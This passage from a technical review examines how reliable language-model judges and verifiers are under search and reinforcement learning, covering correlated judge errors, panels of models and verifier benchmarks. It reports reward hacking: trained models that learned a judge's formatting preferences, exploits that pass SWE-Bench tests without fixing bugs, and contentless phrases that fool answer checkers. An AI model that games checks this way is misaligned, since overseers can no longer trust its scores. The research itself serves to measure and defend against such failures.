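In an example from Iyengar's proof, 60% of wrong answers have a 75% chance of acceptance in each call to the judge, and the other 40% have a 5% chance. One call accepts 47% of wrong answers, and a majority vote over very many calls accepts 60%. Suppose the generator is right 40% of the time. If the judge always accepts 90% of correct answers and never accepts the other 10%, voting accepts no more correct answers than one call does, and precision falls from 56% to 50%. If instead every correct answer has a 60% chance of acceptance in each call, voting raises the true-positive rate from 60% to 100%, and precision rises from 46% to 53%.

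Iyengar tested the condition on stored verdicts from eight language-model judges, treating each call as a verdict from a judge picked at random. On MATH-500, using the majority of nine calls instead of a single call raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, a factor of 1.052, and for correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, a factor of 1.026. Nine calls lowered precision on 61% of the problems, though average precision across problems hardly changed (71.7% and 71.8%).

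A third of the 11,015 wrong MATH-500 answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. If the judges had erred independently at their average rate, the share would have been only about 15%.

The science questions in GPQA gave the opposite result. Nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of correct answers by 7%. Precision improved on 86% of the questions, from an average of 56.9% to 63.8%, and with 64 candidates per question, the share of questions answered correctly rose by 4.8 points. Whether repeated judging helps therefore depends on the material and needs to be tested on a small labelled sample.

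### Requiring every check to pass

Many systems, including Nemotron's, accept an answer only if it passes every check. An extra check can't raise the false-positive rate under this rule, but persistent errors limit how much it helps. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) quantifies this effect.

Suppose a verifier accepts 30% of wrong answers in one check. At one extreme, every wrong answer has the same 30% chance of passing each time, and only 0.24% of them pass five checks. At the other extreme, 30% of wrong answers always pass and the rest never do, so 30% pass five checks and the last four checks reject no additional wrong answers.

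For cases in between, let α be a wrong answer's chance of passing a single check, with values of α that vary from answer to answer. The share of wrong answers that pass k checks is the average of α^k. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer and a share p of the answers is correct, the share of surviving answers that are correct is

p / (p + (1 − p) × average of α^k)

Han's main example uses p = 50%, an average α of 30%, and a correlation of 0.3 between two verdicts on the same wrong answer.

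| Checks passed | Correct, if errors were independent | Correct, with correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

After five checks, the error rate in this example is about 20 times what a developer who assumed the checks were independent would expect, because the checks select for persuasive errors. A random wrong answer has a 30% chance of passing its first check, but one that has passed five checks has a 78% chance of passing the sixth.

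If some wrong answers always pass, adding more checks cannot bring the error rate to zero. When half the answers are correct and 10% of the wrong ones are undetectable, at most 91% of the answers that pass every check are correct.

More checks can do harm if the verifier rejects some correct answers. Suppose errors behave as in the table, and correct answers have varying chances of passing a check, averaging 67%. The share of surviving answers that are correct rises to 78.7% after five checks, then drops to 62.3% after 20. By then, the verifier has rejected most correct answers, while a small group of wrong answers keeps passing.

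Developers can estimate the correlation by running the verifier twice on each of a set of known wrong answers. If it accepts 30% of them on the first run and 15% on both runs, the correlation is about 0.3. If its errors were independent, it would accept only 9% on both. The wrong answers should come from the generator, because the verifier may be better at catching other models' mistakes. Estimating the share of undetectable errors takes more verdicts per answer. In Han's simulations, five verdicts were too few to distinguish errors that always pass from errors that pass 97% of the time, but 50 were enough. Han tested these methods only on simulated data, so estimates of the correlation in real verifiers have to come from other work.

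### Panels of different models

Using a panel of models from different companies is supposed to prevent shared mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how well this works. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The reference label was the majority choice of 100 people.

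Kohli recorded on which items each model was wrong and calculated the average correlation between the errors of two models, which was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an *effective number* of judges:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the effective number is 2.18. Adding more similar models can never raise it above 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

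The majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. The nine judges were unanimous on 319 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong, compared with 0.02% if the judges had been independent. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items.

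Errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same family (0.44) than between models from different families (0.39), and the pair with the most similar errors was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason before answering raised the correlation. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy helped very little.

Some of the errors are debatable, since people also disagree about many of these sentence pairs. But the effective number was still only 2.67 on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and it was 1.99 on RewardBench, where a judge chooses the better of two responses. Kohli did not test the grading of long solutions or code, where the correlation could be different.

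Newer and more accurate judges have more strongly correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench pairs. Each was right 91–93% of the time, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three count as 1.4 independent judges. At these accuracies, when one model is wrong about a pair, each of the others is also wrong about 60% of the time. Under Han's model, these figures imply that all three would be wrong on about 3.5% of pairs, compared with 0.05% for independent judges.

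NVIDIA's jury had a similar make-up, with one leading model from each of three companies. Nobody has measured how correlated these models' errors are on proofs, so the 3.5% can't be applied to this jury. It still shows why agreement among three such models is much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent judges.

Hossain and colleagues found that judges' errors were more independent when a panel mixed strong and weak models. The errors of the leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open models. Adding five open models to a panel of six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, but did not always improve the verdicts. On RewardBench, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. On a set of questions about safe responses, the mixed panel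 scored 71.3%, compared with 68.0%. The researchers caution that the effective number, which measures how much the votes add to the precision of an average, does not predict accuracy.

Because of the same correlation, 1,000 verdicts from ten judges who each grade 100 answers carry much less information than 1,000 independent observations. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 response pairs from one category of RewardBench and tested whether the judges significantly favoured the better responses. The result was significant in 79% of the sets when they treated every vote as a separate observation, and in 52% when they treated every pair as one observation.

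A different type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, a cheaper and faster kind of judge.

### Training a better judge

Another option is to train a judge on human-graded proofs. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) used about 3,000 such proofs to train the open model Qwen3-30B by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its verdict matched the human one.

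They tested it in two ways, each time taking the majority of five verdicts. One test used 204 proofs from recent competitions with reliable human grades. The other used solutions to 19 hard problems with numerical answers. Half of these solutions ended in the right number, so a judge that accepts at random would have a precision of 50% on this set. The last row of the table is calculated from the two above it.

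| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Competition proofs: precision | 23% | 54% |
| Competition proofs: true-positive rate | 100% | 95% |
| Numerical answers: precision | 60% | 63% |
| Numerical answers: true-positive rate | 67% | 17% |
| Numerical answers: false-positive rate | 44% | 10% |

On the proofs, precision more than doubled with little loss. On the numerical answers, the judge became much stricter with right and wrong solutions alike, so its false-positive rate fell by three quarters but its precision barely changed. The researchers judged the change in precision to be within the random variation between runs. Some of the newly rejected solutions may have reached the right number by bad reasoning, which would justify rejecting them. But 37% of the solutions the trained judge accepted still had wrong final answers, so those were certainly wrong.

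Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the judge had learned to spot poorly written proofs, such as those with missing justifications, and had become better calibrated, without getting better at checking the mathematics. Their results with a stricter prompt support this, since changing the instructions had about the same effect as reinforcement learning. With that prompt, the untrained model had a precision of 58% on the proofs and 65% on the numerical answers, where its true-positive rate was 16%.

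They also showed that a judge can score well without reading the mathematics. On a test set of 292 graded proofs, they tried a rule that marks a proof right only if the problem doesn't contain the word "triangle" and the proof contains a row of three dashes. This rule agreed with the human grades 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1 did. It works because models often fail at geometry, and because the models that wrote the most correct proofs also tended to separate sections with dashes. High agreement with the human grades on such a set is therefore weak evidence that an auditor can find mistakes.

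In another trial, GPT-5 graded 48 proofs of two very hard problems, all written by a weaker model and all seriously wrong. It passed seven of them. Its verdicts were right 85% of the time, but an audit based on them would have reported seven successes when there were none. Neither taking the majority of five verdicts nor showing GPT-5 a correct solution helped.

### Audits during training

Training a generator against a judge is also a form of search, because training favours whatever the judge scores highly. *MaxProof*, a report by the Chinese AI company MiniMax on its proof-writing models, describes one such training run in which the judge's mistakes became more common. MiniMax compared the training scores with those of an independent scorer. The share of proofs with a high training score (at least 0.7) and a low independent score (at most 0.3) rose from 2.9% to 8.0%.

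MiniMax calls this a false-positive rate, but it is a share of all proofs, so it depends on both how often the model is wrong and how often the judge accepts a wrong proof. Other evidence suggests that the judge was being fooled. The proofs nearly tripled in length, from 3,500 to 10,000 characters, and 70–80% of them came to use headings such as "Step N" or a section called "Verification". The share that opened with "We are given" rose from 10% to 90%. MiniMax concluded that the model had learned the judge's preferences.

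For its next model, MiniMax rewrote every proof into a uniform format, then had two models grade it with and without a marking scheme. It used the lowest score as the reward. MiniMax accepted that this would reject more correct proofs because it found that a low false-positive rate mattered more for stable training than high average accuracy. NVIDIA made the same choice for its search.

### Checking the auditor

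Developers often check a model auditor by comparing it with a second model. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude both judged 57 mathematical arguments. Both accepted 32, both rejected 14, and they disagreed on 11. In each disagreement, at least one model was wrong. The 32 joint acceptances may include errors that both missed, but the number is unknown without human grades.

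Comparing a model's grades with people's judgments is more informative, though the samples are usually small. *ComBench* (2026), a set of olympiad problems in combinatorics, reports a human review of 50 grades that a model had given to proofs. The reviewers agreed with 45, had minor objections to four and rejected one. The review covered graded proofs in general, and the model's error rate could be higher on proofs selected by search.

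Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, compared 20 models with two human experts on 48 solutions to problems from the USA Mathematical Olympiad. The experts gave the same mark out of 7 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. Their agreement was 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and no model agreed with the human grades that well. The solutions contained errors that the researchers had planted, which may be easier or harder to find than the errors a model makes by itself.

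People need to recheck the answers that the auditor passed in an audit of selected outputs. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of research-level proofs in theoretical computer science, has three separate GPT-5.5 judges vote on each proof and does not count the verdicts of a system's own verifier. One of its developers reviewed 10 accepted proofs and found all 10 correct. With only 10 proofs reviewed, the true error rate among accepted proofs could still be as high as 26%. Larger samples of human grades also let researchers correct an audit for the auditor's mistakes.

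## Benchmarks built from hard, altered and adversarial solutions

Auditing a search requires running it, and the result holds only for that generator, verifier and search size. It takes less work to collect wrong solutions of the kind a search would return and count how many a verifier accepts. Other researchers can then test new verifiers on the same collection without running a search.

The hard part of building these benchmarks is finding suitable wrong solutions. Verifiers often reject random wrong solutions easily, but a long search tends to return the rare ones they miss. Some benchmarks use mistakes that strong models make on difficult problems. Others insert an error into a correct solution, or use solutions that a model has adjusted until the verifier accepts them. The source of the errors can change the measured false-positive rate as much as the choice of verifier does.

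### Mistakes that strong models make

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses 80 problems from ten recent mathematics competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote one solution per problem, divided into steps, without web search or code. The researchers dropped garbled solutions and those with only a few long, dense steps, which left 200 solutions with 1,860 steps in total.

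Fifty-two annotators, 35 of them with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, marked every step. Grading one solution took 90 minutes on average, and reviewing the grades took another 63. A step counted as wrong if it contained a mistake, made an unjustified leap or relied on an earlier wrong step, even if its own reasoning was sound. By this standard, 42% of the steps were wrong. The published rates imply that only 42 of the 200 solutions were right throughout.

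Pandit and colleagues then asked 29 verifiers to judge each step and counted a solution as accepted if the verifier marked every step correct. The table shows seven of the verifiers. The last column is calculated from the 42 correct and 158 wrong solutions.

| Verifier | Wrong steps accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Correct solutions accepted | Share of accepted solutions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
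| GPT-5 | 21% | 6% | 86% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21% | 9% | 81% | 31% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38% | 20% | 88% | 46% |
| o3 | 38% | 24% | 90% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 41% | 98% | 61% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 80% | 98% | 75% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90% | 84% | 98% | 76% |

A verifier that accepted everything would score 79% in the last column, so the two weakest models are almost useless here. They fail by marking nearly every step correct. For example, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B accepted a step in which Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input. It also accepted a step by Claude Sonnet 4 that left out a necessary case.

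Verifiers catch wrong solutions more often than wrong steps because a single objection anywhere is enough to reject a solution. GPT-5 rejected 148 of the 158 wrong solutions, but the published scores imply that the first step it flagged was the first wrong step in only 107 of them. In the other 41, it either objected to a sound step or overlooked the first error and objected to something later. A search that kept producing variants of one of these 41 solutions with the same mistake might eventually find one that GPT-5 accepts.

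More reasoning improved the verdicts. gpt-oss-20b's score, which combines the true-positive and true-negative rates for steps, rose from 59.7 at its lowest reasoning setting to 70.9 at its highest. Taking the majority of up to 16 verdicts at the lowest setting barely changed the score.

Results also depended on which model had written the solution. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all found Claude Sonnet 4's mistakes the easiest to catch and Gemini 2.5 Pro's the hardest. If stronger generators make subtler errors, that would explain the first result but not the second, since GPT-5 wrote more fully correct solutions than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also lenient with its own work. It accepted 93% of the correct steps in its own solutions and 85% of those in GPT-5's, and it caught a smaller share of the wrong steps in its own solutions than in the other models'. A system in which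 one model both writes and checks the solutions may therefore do worse than the table suggests.

These errors are natural, but search did not select them. Each model wrote one solution per problem, so the collection is a typical sample from strong generators on hard problems. In the earlier example where 0.5% of samples outscore every correct answer, a set of 200 solutions has a 37% chance of containing none of those samples, compared with 8% for a search with 500 draws.

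### Comparing verifiers at the same strictness

In the table above, o3 accepts more correct solutions than gpt-oss-120b but also more wrong ones, so neither column alone shows which is the better verifier. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by letting each method reject at most 5% of valid solutions, then measuring what share of the invalid ones it catches. They do this because valid solutions are rare in research and rejecting one is a serious loss, while every invalid solution that gets through takes up an expert's time.

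The researchers tested three methods with gpt-oss-120b. The first used a single verdict on the whole solution. The second took 16 verdicts and rejected the solution if the share of negative ones reached a threshold. The third, their own method, separates finding errors from confirming them. The model splits the solution into halves and quarters and looks for possible errors in the whole and in each part. It then examines each proposed error 16 times, deciding each time whether the error is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. The method rejects the solution if any proposed error gets enough "serious" verdicts.

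| Share of invalid solutions caught, with at most 5% of valid ones rejected | Hard2Verify | Putnam100 (competition problems) | FirstProof-Eval (research problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single verdict | 54.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 16 verdicts | 69.2% | 38.4% | 35.9% |
| Separate search and confirmation | 84.7% | 70.4% | 58.0% |

The two zeros arise because a single verdict rejected more than 5% of the valid solutions on those sets. A yes-or-no verdict has no threshold to relax, so the only permitted rule was to accept everything, even if the verdict could catch some errors. With several verdicts, the threshold can be adjusted, but the gain from adding more levels off after a few dozen.

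Nie and colleagues also give a formula for the reading cost. If p is the share of valid candidates, the number of accepted candidates an expert reads for each valid one is

1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) / (p(1 − FNR))

where TNR is the true-negative rate and FNR is the share of valid solutions that the verifier rejects. This is one divided by precision. If one candidate in 100 is valid and the rates from Hard2Verify hold, the expert would read about 49 accepted candidates per valid solution with a single verdict, 33 with 16 verdicts and 17 with the new method. Even the best of the three would then return wrong solutions 94% of the time.

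The measured rates are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose each threshold on the same solutions they used for scoring. Hard2Verify has only 42 valid solutions, so the 5% limit allows just two rejections, and a single unusual solution can move the threshold a long way. Putnam100's valid solutions are the official ones and its invalid solutions come from models, so a verifier might partly tell them apart by style. Training the model that confirms errors raised the catch rate on Putnam100 from 70.4% to 89.6%, but the rate on Hard2Verify fell slightly, from 84.7% to 83.2%. The researchers attribute this to errors in Hard2Verify that the search step never proposes, so training the confirming model cannot recover them.

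Errors that have survived other checks are closer to what a search returns. Using stronger models, Nie and colleagues applied their method to 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI and found mistakes in all of them that OpenAI's internal models had missed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main results still held after corrections. Polished work can therefore contain such errors, but 11 preprints with correctable mistakes can't be used to estimate how often a returned proof is wrong.

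### Errors put in on purpose

An expert can take hours to find a natural mistake in a proof. Someone who plants a mistake already knows where it is and can choose its type and severity.

Ospanov and colleagues compared models with human graders on 48 solutions, which they made by altering correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. For each one, they drew a target grade from 0 to 7 and introduced errors that would lose the corresponding points under the marking scheme, such as applying a lemma without justification. An error in a fundamental step lost more points because later points depended on that step.

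They also built TROJAN, which produces such proofs automatically. A language model receives the problem, a correct solution, the marking scheme and a target score for each criterion. It rewrites the solution with errors that match the target scores, then reviews and revises the result. The process stops when the proof passes review twice in a row, or after five rounds. Two experts graded 50 of these proofs, and the intended grade was within one point of the human grade about 83% of the time.

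Models' agreement with the reference grades was 0.07 lower on the human-made proofs than on TROJAN's proofs for the same competition, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The review step may explain part of this difference. If the reviewing model cannot see a planted error, it will probably grade the proof higher than intended and ask for changes. The process would then favour errors that a language model can notice, unlike search, which favours errors the model misses.

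The results are agreement scores, which cannot be converted into false-positive rates, though they show whether graders are too generous or too strict. Gemini 3 Pro gave 1.4 points too many on average, Qwen3.5-27B 1.8 and Kimi K2.5 2.2, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.6 too few. These figures are from majority votes over 16 attempts, with a correct solution and a marking scheme provided. Verifiers inside a search rarely have a correct solution to compare with, and without one, no model's agreement with the human grades exceeded 0.53, compared with 0.76 between the two experts.

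*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that reject a flawed solution also correctly identify the flaw. Its five datasets cover subjects from medicine to programming. Some of the flaws are mistakes that models made, and others were written by experts or inserted by models at experts' request. In one dataset, experts wrote a correct and a flawed solution to each of 191 graduate-level science questions.

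On those questions, the best model had an F1 score of 0.80 at telling correct solutions from flawed ones. F1 combines precision with the true-positive rate, and a verifier that accepted everything would score 0.67 because half the solutions are correct. The best model identified the first error in 69% of the flawed solutions. When o3 was shown both the correct and the flawed version, it agreed with the experts about the first error only 79% of the time, so some of the disagreement is about where an error begins. GPT-4o was close to stronger models at spotting flawed solutions but much worse at explaining the flaw.

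The flaws in these solutions generally lead to a wrong conclusion, so a verifier that can answer the question itself can reject the solution without following its reasoning. Recchia and colleagues prevented this in a test on programs by selecting arguments that correctly said whether a program worked but gave faulty reasons. The best model found the fault in 40% of these arguments, and human experts in 26%. Search that rewards only correct final answers can return this kind of solution, as seen in the human audits of flawed reasoning. Recchia and colleagues warn that their planted errors are partly artificial and may differ from those of a model trying to deceive.

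Small alterations can also test verifiers of code and other computer tasks. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied agents that write a verifier for a task before any solution exists. To test these verifiers, they made *near-misses*, which are correct solutions with one thing missing or broken. For software bugs, they deleted one added line from the reference fix. For customer-service tasks, they replayed an agent's actions without its last change to the database. For command-line tasks, they cut the reference script short or corrupted one output file.

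The researchers took labels from each benchmark's official verifier after several checks. In one check, they deleted part of the verifier and required at least one candidate to expose the deletion, which shows that the candidates cover that part of the task. They also removed any wrong candidate that the official verifier accepted, since its label would have been wrong. This made the labels more reliable but removed the near-misses that a verifier had accepted, which are the most useful for studying false positives.

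The agent-written verifiers mostly made the opposite mistake, rejecting correct solutions. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, verifiers from the researchers' own system accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that most of their candidates are constructed and that real attempts may be harder to judge. A reference fix with one line missing is still almost entirely correct. A model that misunderstands a bug may write a complete, consistent fix for the wrong problem, and testing on near-misses does not show whether a verifier would catch that.

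### Solutions tuned to pass

A verifier may miss a natural or planted error by accident, so searching for wrong solutions that pass is a more demanding test. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) does this for SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of software bugs whose tests serve as the verifier. It confirms each exploit by running it against the reference fix, whereas similar audits rely on people or language-model judges. In earlier work that the paper cites, one such judge detected malicious patches on the same benchmark with an accuracy of only 55.4%. For R2E-Gym, a training set for software agents, the exploits allowed only a weaker check, and the audit reports a range.

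An audit that counts the tasks with at least one successful exploit measures the share of tasks where a search of a given size can find a gap in the tests. This differs from a false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong patches that pass the tests. Repeating the audit on the same tasks with more attempts would directly measure the effect of search effort.

The share of test suites found to be weak depends heavily on how hard one looks for flaws. Zhang and colleagues report that a year after SWE-Bench Verified was released, an outside review found tests that accepted wrong patches on 26 of its 500 tasks, or about 5%. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* cites an audit of 1,968 command-line tasks in which agents looking for ways to cheat succeeded on 323, or 16%. In the most extreme case, a single exploit scored 100% on SWE-Bench Verified and two other benchmarks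 without solving any task. The fault was in how the official checkers ran the tests and relied on their output, so adding more tests would not have fixed it.

An attacker's measured success rate may be too low for a stronger attacker, or for the same one with more time. It will be too high for an ordinary generator, which is trying to fix the bug and so fools the tests less often than a model that is trying to cheat. Training can narrow that difference, because a generator rewarded whenever its patch passes can learn the same tricks.

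### Low acceptance of attacks can mislead

A verifier that rejects everything has a false-positive rate of zero. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *VerifierBench* that this is a common problem when models write the verifiers. They gave agents 222 tasks involving tool calls, changes to a simulated environment or software fixes, and asked for a program that accepts valid solutions and rejects invalid ones. They then ran each program on hidden cases, 4,993 in all. The 1,566 valid cases included many that solved the task in an unexpected but permitted way. Another 2,629 had ordinary errors, and 798 were attacks that exploited missing checks, faked signs of success or interfered with the checking.

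| Model that wrote the verifiers | Attacks accepted | Valid solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 56.8% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 3.7% | 21.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.0% | 31.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.4% | 67.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 13.4% | 70.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.5% | 67.7% |

Verifiers from Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini, a small ByteDance model, accepted attacks half as often as GPT-6 Astra's but rejected four in five valid solutions. On tasks that change a simulated environment, GPT-5.6 Sol's verifiers accepted none of the attacks but only 23.0% of the valid solutions. On software tasks, the attack acceptance rate rounded to zero for 17 of the 19 models. Those 17 ranged from −25.9 to 76.9 on a score that combines both kinds of error, where a verifier that always gives the same verdict gets 0 and a perfect one gets 100.

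Most of the wrongful rejections came from verifiers that rejected every case of their task. For example, GPT-6 Astra wrote a verifier for a banking task that listed the operations a solution could use but left out a permitted read-only query, so it rejected all nine valid solutions. The agent had used up its trial runs and never confirmed that a correct solution could pass. In a separate set of 222 verifiers by the same model, 68 to 75 rejected everything, depending on the settings.

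A verifier that rejects everything never causes search to return a wrong answer, because search returns nothing. Including such verifiers in the average makes the share of attacks accepted look lower than it is on tasks where search can return an answer. If the verifiers for a third of the tasks reject every candidate and the average share over all tasks is 7%, the share on the remaining tasks is 10.5%. Giving GPT-6 Astra more time to reason did not reliably improve its verifiers. On tool-call tasks, they accepted 63 more valid solutions but also 128 more invalid ones, and they rejected only three invalid solutions that they had accepted before.

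Yin and colleagues excluded 45 of their original 267 tasks because the source benchmarks' verifiers or answer keys were faulty. On 35 of the excluded tasks, the official software counted skipped tests as passes.

### From a benchmark rate to a search

The selected error rate depends on what share of the candidate solutions are correct, and in a benchmark the builders set that share by choosing the solutions. In Hard2Verify, where 21% of the solutions are correct, GPT-5 accepted 6.3% of the wrong solutions and 85.7% of the correct ones. If both rates stayed the same in a search that returns any accepted candidate, 22% of its answers would be wrong when 21% of candidates are correct. The figure would be 5% if 60% of candidates were correct, and 78% if only 2% were.

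The two rates would probably change. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, scored 78.3 at finding the first error in a solution on ProcessBench, an earlier collection with mostly easier problems and weaker generators, but 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5. The mix of errors also changes as a search grows, and no set of solutions collected in advance can reproduce that mix for every search size.

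A benchmark can also overstate how much search hurts a verifier's accuracy. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro write up to 200 solutions per question and score each one up to 50 times. On questions where at least one candidate had the right answer but a simple vote failed to pick it, the verifier's accuracy rose as the pool grew, even though a larger pool contains more wrong candidates that it could choose.

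Zhao and colleagues argue that correct solutions differ in quality, so a larger pool is more likely to include one clear and complete enough for the verifier to recognise. On one competition problem, 124 of the 200 solutions gave the answer 1, and only one gave the correct answer, 601. The verifier scored that solution at 98% and none of the 124 above 36%. A benchmark with one or two correct solutions per problem cannot measure the benefit of a larger pool. Zhao and colleagues graded by final answer, so some of the chosen solutions may have had faulty reasoning.

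Comparing verifiers is safer than forecasting their selected error rates, provided that they judge the same solutions against the same labels. If search returns a random accepted candidate, the verifier with the lower ratio of false-positive to true-positive rate (f/t) has the lower selected error rate however often the generator is right, as long as both rates stay the same on the candidates search produces. On Hard2Verify, f/t is 0.07 for GPT-5, 0.12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.23 for gpt-oss-120b and 0.27 for o3. The gap between the first two arises mainly because GPT-5 accepted 10 wrong solutions and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 15, and it could easily be due to chance. The ratio does not settle the comparison if search returns the top-scoring candidate.

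Comparing one verifier across several generators is also informative if the problems are the same, as is comparing different amounts of effort on the same tasks. Comparing rates from different benchmarks is not informative. For example, GPT-5's rate was 6.3% on olympiad proofs and GPT-5.6 Sol's programs accepted 0.8% of attacks, but the tasks, kinds of error and verifiers were different, so the lower rate does not show that verifiers have improved.

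If a verifier accepts a known wrong solution, a search that reaches that solution can return it, however low the verifier's average false-positive rate. Rejecting every attack in a collection is weaker evidence about the verifier, because other attacks may still work.

Benchmark builders sometimes make a test harder by keeping only the wrong solutions that a particular verifier accepted. That verifier's false-positive rate on the benchmark is then 100% by construction, and verifiers that make similar mistakes will also score badly. A different verifier may look much better only because the builders never searched for wrong solutions that it accepts. A fair comparison needs wrong solutions selected against each verifier under test, or wrong solutions collected without using any of them.

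## Case reports: answer checkers fooled by formatting, empty text and hedging

Even when a question has a short reference answer, a rule that compares text can fail to recognise that 45° and π/4 are the same angle. Developers therefore often use *model-based answer checkers*, which are language models that are given the reference answer and decide whether a response matches it. Some of these checkers accept responses that contain no answer at all, although matching answers should be easier than judging a proof, where even a strong judge can miss a plausible mistake.

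In reinforcement learning, the checker's verdict on each response is its reward, and training makes rewarded kinds of response more likely. Best-of-N only chooses among responses the generator already writes, but training changes what the generator writes, so a pattern that fools the checker can spread from a few samples to nearly all of them.

### A training run that collapsed

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed the problem when a training run went wrong. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the checker, and responses shrank to under 30 tokens (words or parts of words). They then gave the trained model 5,000 other questions. In 94% of cases, it wrote one short phrase announcing that reasoning would follow, and then stopped. Most of the other responses were similar phrases. The checker accepted about 90%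 of all the responses.

To find out how common the weakness was, the researchers wrote ten responses with no content. Four were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and six were headings or opening phrases in four languages. They paired each response with about 18,000 questions from five test sets, two of general questions and three of maths problems. Each checker saw the question, the reference answer and the response, and general-purpose models had to reply with only yes or no. Since none of the responses contains an answer, every acceptance is a false positive, and the share accepted is the false-positive rate.

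| Checker | Contentless responses accepted, average | Highest rate for one response on one test set | Accuracy on ordinary answers (VerifyBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.7% |
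| Multi-sub RM (trained as a checker) | 1.1% | 11.5% | 95.0% |
| Master-RM-7B (the retrained checker) | 0.1% | 2.9% | 94.5% |

On VerifyBench, a public set of answers with human labels, the checker from the collapsed run was right 94.3% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. You could not predict from that accuracy that it would accept two-thirds of contentless responses.

The researchers suspect that large models sometimes solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of the response, which they occasionally saw Claude Sonnet 4 do. An experiment supports this: removing the question from the prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. The rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on NaturalReasoning, a set of general questions where a checker often needs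 the question to tell whether two answers are equivalent.

If checkers accept contentless responses because they solve the questions themselves, they should accept more of them on easy questions than on hard ones. GPT-4o and o1 both do, with GPT-4o accepting 21.5% on GSM8K and 3.6% on AIME problems. But Claude Sonnet 4 accepts 4.7% on GSM8K and 28.2% on AIME, so there is probably more than one cause.

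Asking for written reasoning and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Blocking known phrases would not have solved the problem either. The researchers searched 1.5 million short texts for ones similar in meaning to three of their phrases and tested six of the closest matches on GPT-4o, which accepted an average of 5% to 26% of them, depending on the test set.

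### Retraining the checker

To fix this weakness, Zhao, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini solve 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each solution and labelled these fragments wrong. They added the fragments to 160,000 graded answers collected by other researchers and trained two Qwen2.5 models on the combined set. None of the ten test responses was among the fragments. The smaller model accepted 0.1% of contentless responses and the larger one 0.8%, and both remained accurate on ordinary answers.

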